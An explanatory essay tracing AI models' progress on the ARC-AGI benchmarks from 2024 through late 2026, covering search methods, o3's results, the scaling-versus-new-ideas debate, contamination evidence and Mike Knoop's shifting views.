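By June 2024, language models had stalled on ARC only when researchers prompted them directly with the puzzles. Their best scores with this method had stayed low for four years. In December 2024 a model passed 85%, and by November 2026 the leading model scored above 95% on all three versions of the benchmark. It is less clear whether this progress took new ideas, as Knoop thought it would, or mostly more scaling.

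### What 2024 models could do with search

GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set when prompted directly, but it could solve far more puzzles with a search built around it. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes one such search, which took about six days of work. Greenblatt showed the model each puzzle as an image and as text, and asked it to reason about the rule and then write a Python program to apply it. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each got wrong, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. He then took a majority vote among the programs that reproduced every example.

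This method scored 50% on 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set with three guesses per puzzle, and 48% with the two that the official rules allow. The repairs added 13 points. In the version that ARC Prize verified, GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*. That version scored 43% on the semi-private set.

The score kept rising with more programs, but only by about three points per doubling, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take some two million programs per puzzle. He blamed much of the shortfall on GPT-4o's poor vision, because it couldn't read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12. Patel was therefore at least partly right to suspect that poor vision was limiting the models.

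"Progress has not stalled," Greenblatt wrote, and he expected scale to solve ARC as it had solved other benchmarks. He also disputed Chollet's view that LLMs learn nothing new while they run. A few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have worked out much of each rule from the examples. He accepted that this learning was weak, because he had needed thousands of tries.

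Berman's method, in which a model improves its own best programs, did better later in the year. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the semi-private set from 14% to 53.6% and reached 58.5% on the public evaluation set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the method used at most 500 programs per puzzle, about a quarter as many as Greenblatt's verified run.

These results show that direct prompting, which produced the flat scores that shocked Knoop, badly understated what the models of 2024 could do. They don't prove that the models were improving, because a fair test would require running GPT-3 or GPT-4 in the same loops.

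### The o3 test of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, it scored 82.8% and 91.5%.

The latest estimates in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put the cost of the semi-private runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. These figures are rough because they use the price of a later model, o3-pro. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

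The preview couldn't win the prize because the contest had closed in November, and a secret model running on OpenAI's servers would have broken the rules anyway. But the cheaper run fit the second leaderboard's spending limit and took first place there.

OpenAI had trained the model on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, since that set is meant for training. OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the model's training data. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version trained without them, so it couldn't say how much they had helped.

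The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both settings. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard.

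The fall from 75.7% to 53% doesn't isolate the value of training on ARC, because OpenAI had also cut the computing power available for each answer and tuned the model for chat. Without any special search around it, the released o3 still roughly matched Berman's score.

### Was o3 a new idea or more scaling?

Chollet thought that o3 confirmed the need for new ideas. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. He said he could only speculate about how o3 worked, but in his account it searches through possible chains of reasoning until it finds one that fits the puzzle, rather than just fetching a stored pattern. Each chain works as a program written in plain language. He guessed that a second model evaluated the chains and steered the search, somewhat as in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero.

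OpenAI's staff described a more ordinary method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the o-series models were still "just" LLMs trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In its announcement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *o3*, OpenAI credited "further scaling up RL beyond o1", its previous reasoning model.

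A commenter in that discussion passed on a rumour that o3 simply wrote 1,024 separate chains and chose the most common answer, with no elaborate search. Voting of this kind can help a lot. If the right answer turns up in 20% of attempts and no single wrong answer turns up in more than 10%, six attempts could easily miss the right answer, but it would almost certainly be the most common among 1,024.

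ARC Prize's figures fit the rumour. The two semi-private runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 56,000 per attempt in both. The larger run therefore looks like the smaller one repeated about 170 times. This is evidence against a single large search that grows with the budget, but o3 could still have tried and dropped many ideas within each attempt.

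The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to, because McAleese was describing how OpenAI trained the model and Chollet was describing what it does when it runs. Reinforcement learning could teach an LLM to propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails on the second, which is a kind of search even if nobody programmed one.

A stall in research is unlikely under either account. If Chollet was right, larger versions of GPT-4 would not have been enough, and Knoop was right that progress needed a new idea. But researchers were already working on that idea when he spoke. Chollet mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 three months after the podcast. The preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, against GPT-4o's 5%. The products that outsiders could test had stalled, and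 research seemed to have stalled too because laboratories kept their work secret, which Knoop himself complained about.

If OpenAI's staff were right, scaling had continued through reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers from an OpenAI graph that o3's reasoning training used ten times as much computing power as o1's. OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, calls reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling" because they use more computation for each answer as well as in training. In December 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that simply making models larger was bringing smaller gains on hard benchmarks, but thought that overall progress had, if anything, sped up.

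The second account seems closer to what OpenAI built. But training LLMs this way at scale was new enough in 2024 that Knoop could fairly call it a new idea.

### From under 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

Progress after o3 was fast on every version of the benchmark. The table shows selected models, with 2026 figures from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
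| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53% | 2.9% | — |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 72.8% | 17.6% | — |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 86.2% | 52.9% | — |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first publicly released model to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1 was probably GPT-5.2, on 11 December 2025, a year after the o3 preview and 18 months after the prize launched. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports scores of 86.2% for the Thinking version and 90.5% for the more expensive Pro version. Pro cost $11.64 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That is about 1/390 of the cost of the o3 preview's best run, and roughly double what ARC Prize had paid people.

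Google has a rival claim, because a preview of its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 87.5% in November, at a presumed $44.26 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Counting that preview would move the date by only a few weeks, but also counting the o3 preview would move it further.

ARC-AGI-3 was much harder for models at first. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% and humans scored 100%, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which draws on an interview with Knoop. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring. As with the older puzzles, the human figure doesn't describe a typical person. The scoring compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, and OpenAI later estimated that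 the average human tester scored 48%.

Some of this weakness came from the test's software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. These changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

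According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all customers, were not built for ARC, and were reported along with the cost. This seems right, since human players also remember what they were thinking on their previous move.

Scores still depended on the settings in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with retained reasoning and summaries. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. Even the lower score was about eight times GPT-5.6's score on the hidden games in July.

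### Did the models just learn ARC?

The laboratories may simply have trained their models on ARC-like puzzles, and the organisers found some evidence of this. They send each grid to a model as digits, without mentioning ARC or saying that the digits stand for colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits.

*ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model, and that familiarity can still raise scores on a benchmark with hidden puzzles if those puzzles resemble the public ones. It was unclear whether the laboratories had included the data on purpose, or how much it had helped. Knowing the colour code proves that a model has seen ARC data before, but it isn't enough to solve a hidden puzzle.

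Poetiq, a startup that built a search around commercial models, said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) points out that the companies behind the underlying models might have. With Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq's system raised the verified score from 31% to 54%, so the search helped, but Poetiq's denial doesn't rule out that training on the benchmark contributed to the first 31%.

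Familiarity alone also doesn't explain the size of the gains well. Contest teams trained their models on huge collections of ARC-like puzzles, yet the best scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Those models were far smaller, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that practice puzzles alone aren't enough. Gemini 3 also made obvious mistakes on dozens of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), which is odd if it had mainly learned to imitate that benchmark.

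The autumn 2026 results give the objection more support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, not far behind Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 5.81% to Sonnet's 72.44%. The wider gap on ARC-AGI-3 is probably partly because the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, and partly because some of the puzzle scores reflect practice with the format.

For the leading models, ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence of real progress, because its format was new and they started near zero. The scores can't rule out that the laboratories built their own practice games after seeing the public ones. But such practice is unlikely to explain nearly all of the rise from below 1% to 100% on hidden games in eight months.

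### How Knoop's account changed

Before the o3 test, Knoop had already stopped claiming that progress was stalled. In the ARC Prize post announcing the 2024 winners, he wrote that progress towards AGI "had stalled" when the prize launched but was "no longer stalled". He credited DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, published in July, and the o1 preview, published in September. He called o1 the biggest leap in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019.

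Knoop had told Patel that the case for a stall would be stronger if ARC remained unbeaten. ARC was still unbeaten after the contest, but Knoop now thought the stall was over. He used the result to support a different claim, that AGI still needed new ideas.

Knoop also still opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Greenblatt had written in June that Knoop opposed it because he thought LLMs wouldn't scale, and had warned that a mistake about scaling could lead people to underestimate the dangers. In the December post, Knoop called the bill "deeply rooted in this scaling belief" and said the governor had been right to veto it because AGI still required innovation.

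By June 2025 Knoop was more pessimistic again. TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025) summarises him as saying that progress had slowed, that ARC-AGI-2 remained far from solved, and that a lack of ideas, not computing power, was holding back AGI. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in the table above rose from 2.9% in April 2025 to 52.9% in December.

In a December 2025 post for ARC Prize (2025), he conceded more. He now considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of LLMs. He wrote that they could reliably automate a task, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and something could check the answers. He thought reaching the grand prize score on the first two versions of ARC was mainly an engineering problem, but that new ideas were still needed to do it efficiently and to separate reasoning from knowledge. He described machines that adapt efficiently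 enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations as "well within the realm of science fiction".

In the same post, he looked forward to ARC-AGI-3 because it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems learn, measured by the number of actions they take. When it launched in March 2026, the comparison heavily favoured humans. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The measure excludes the cost of running the model and what it learned in training, so Knoop could still argue that people learn more efficiently.
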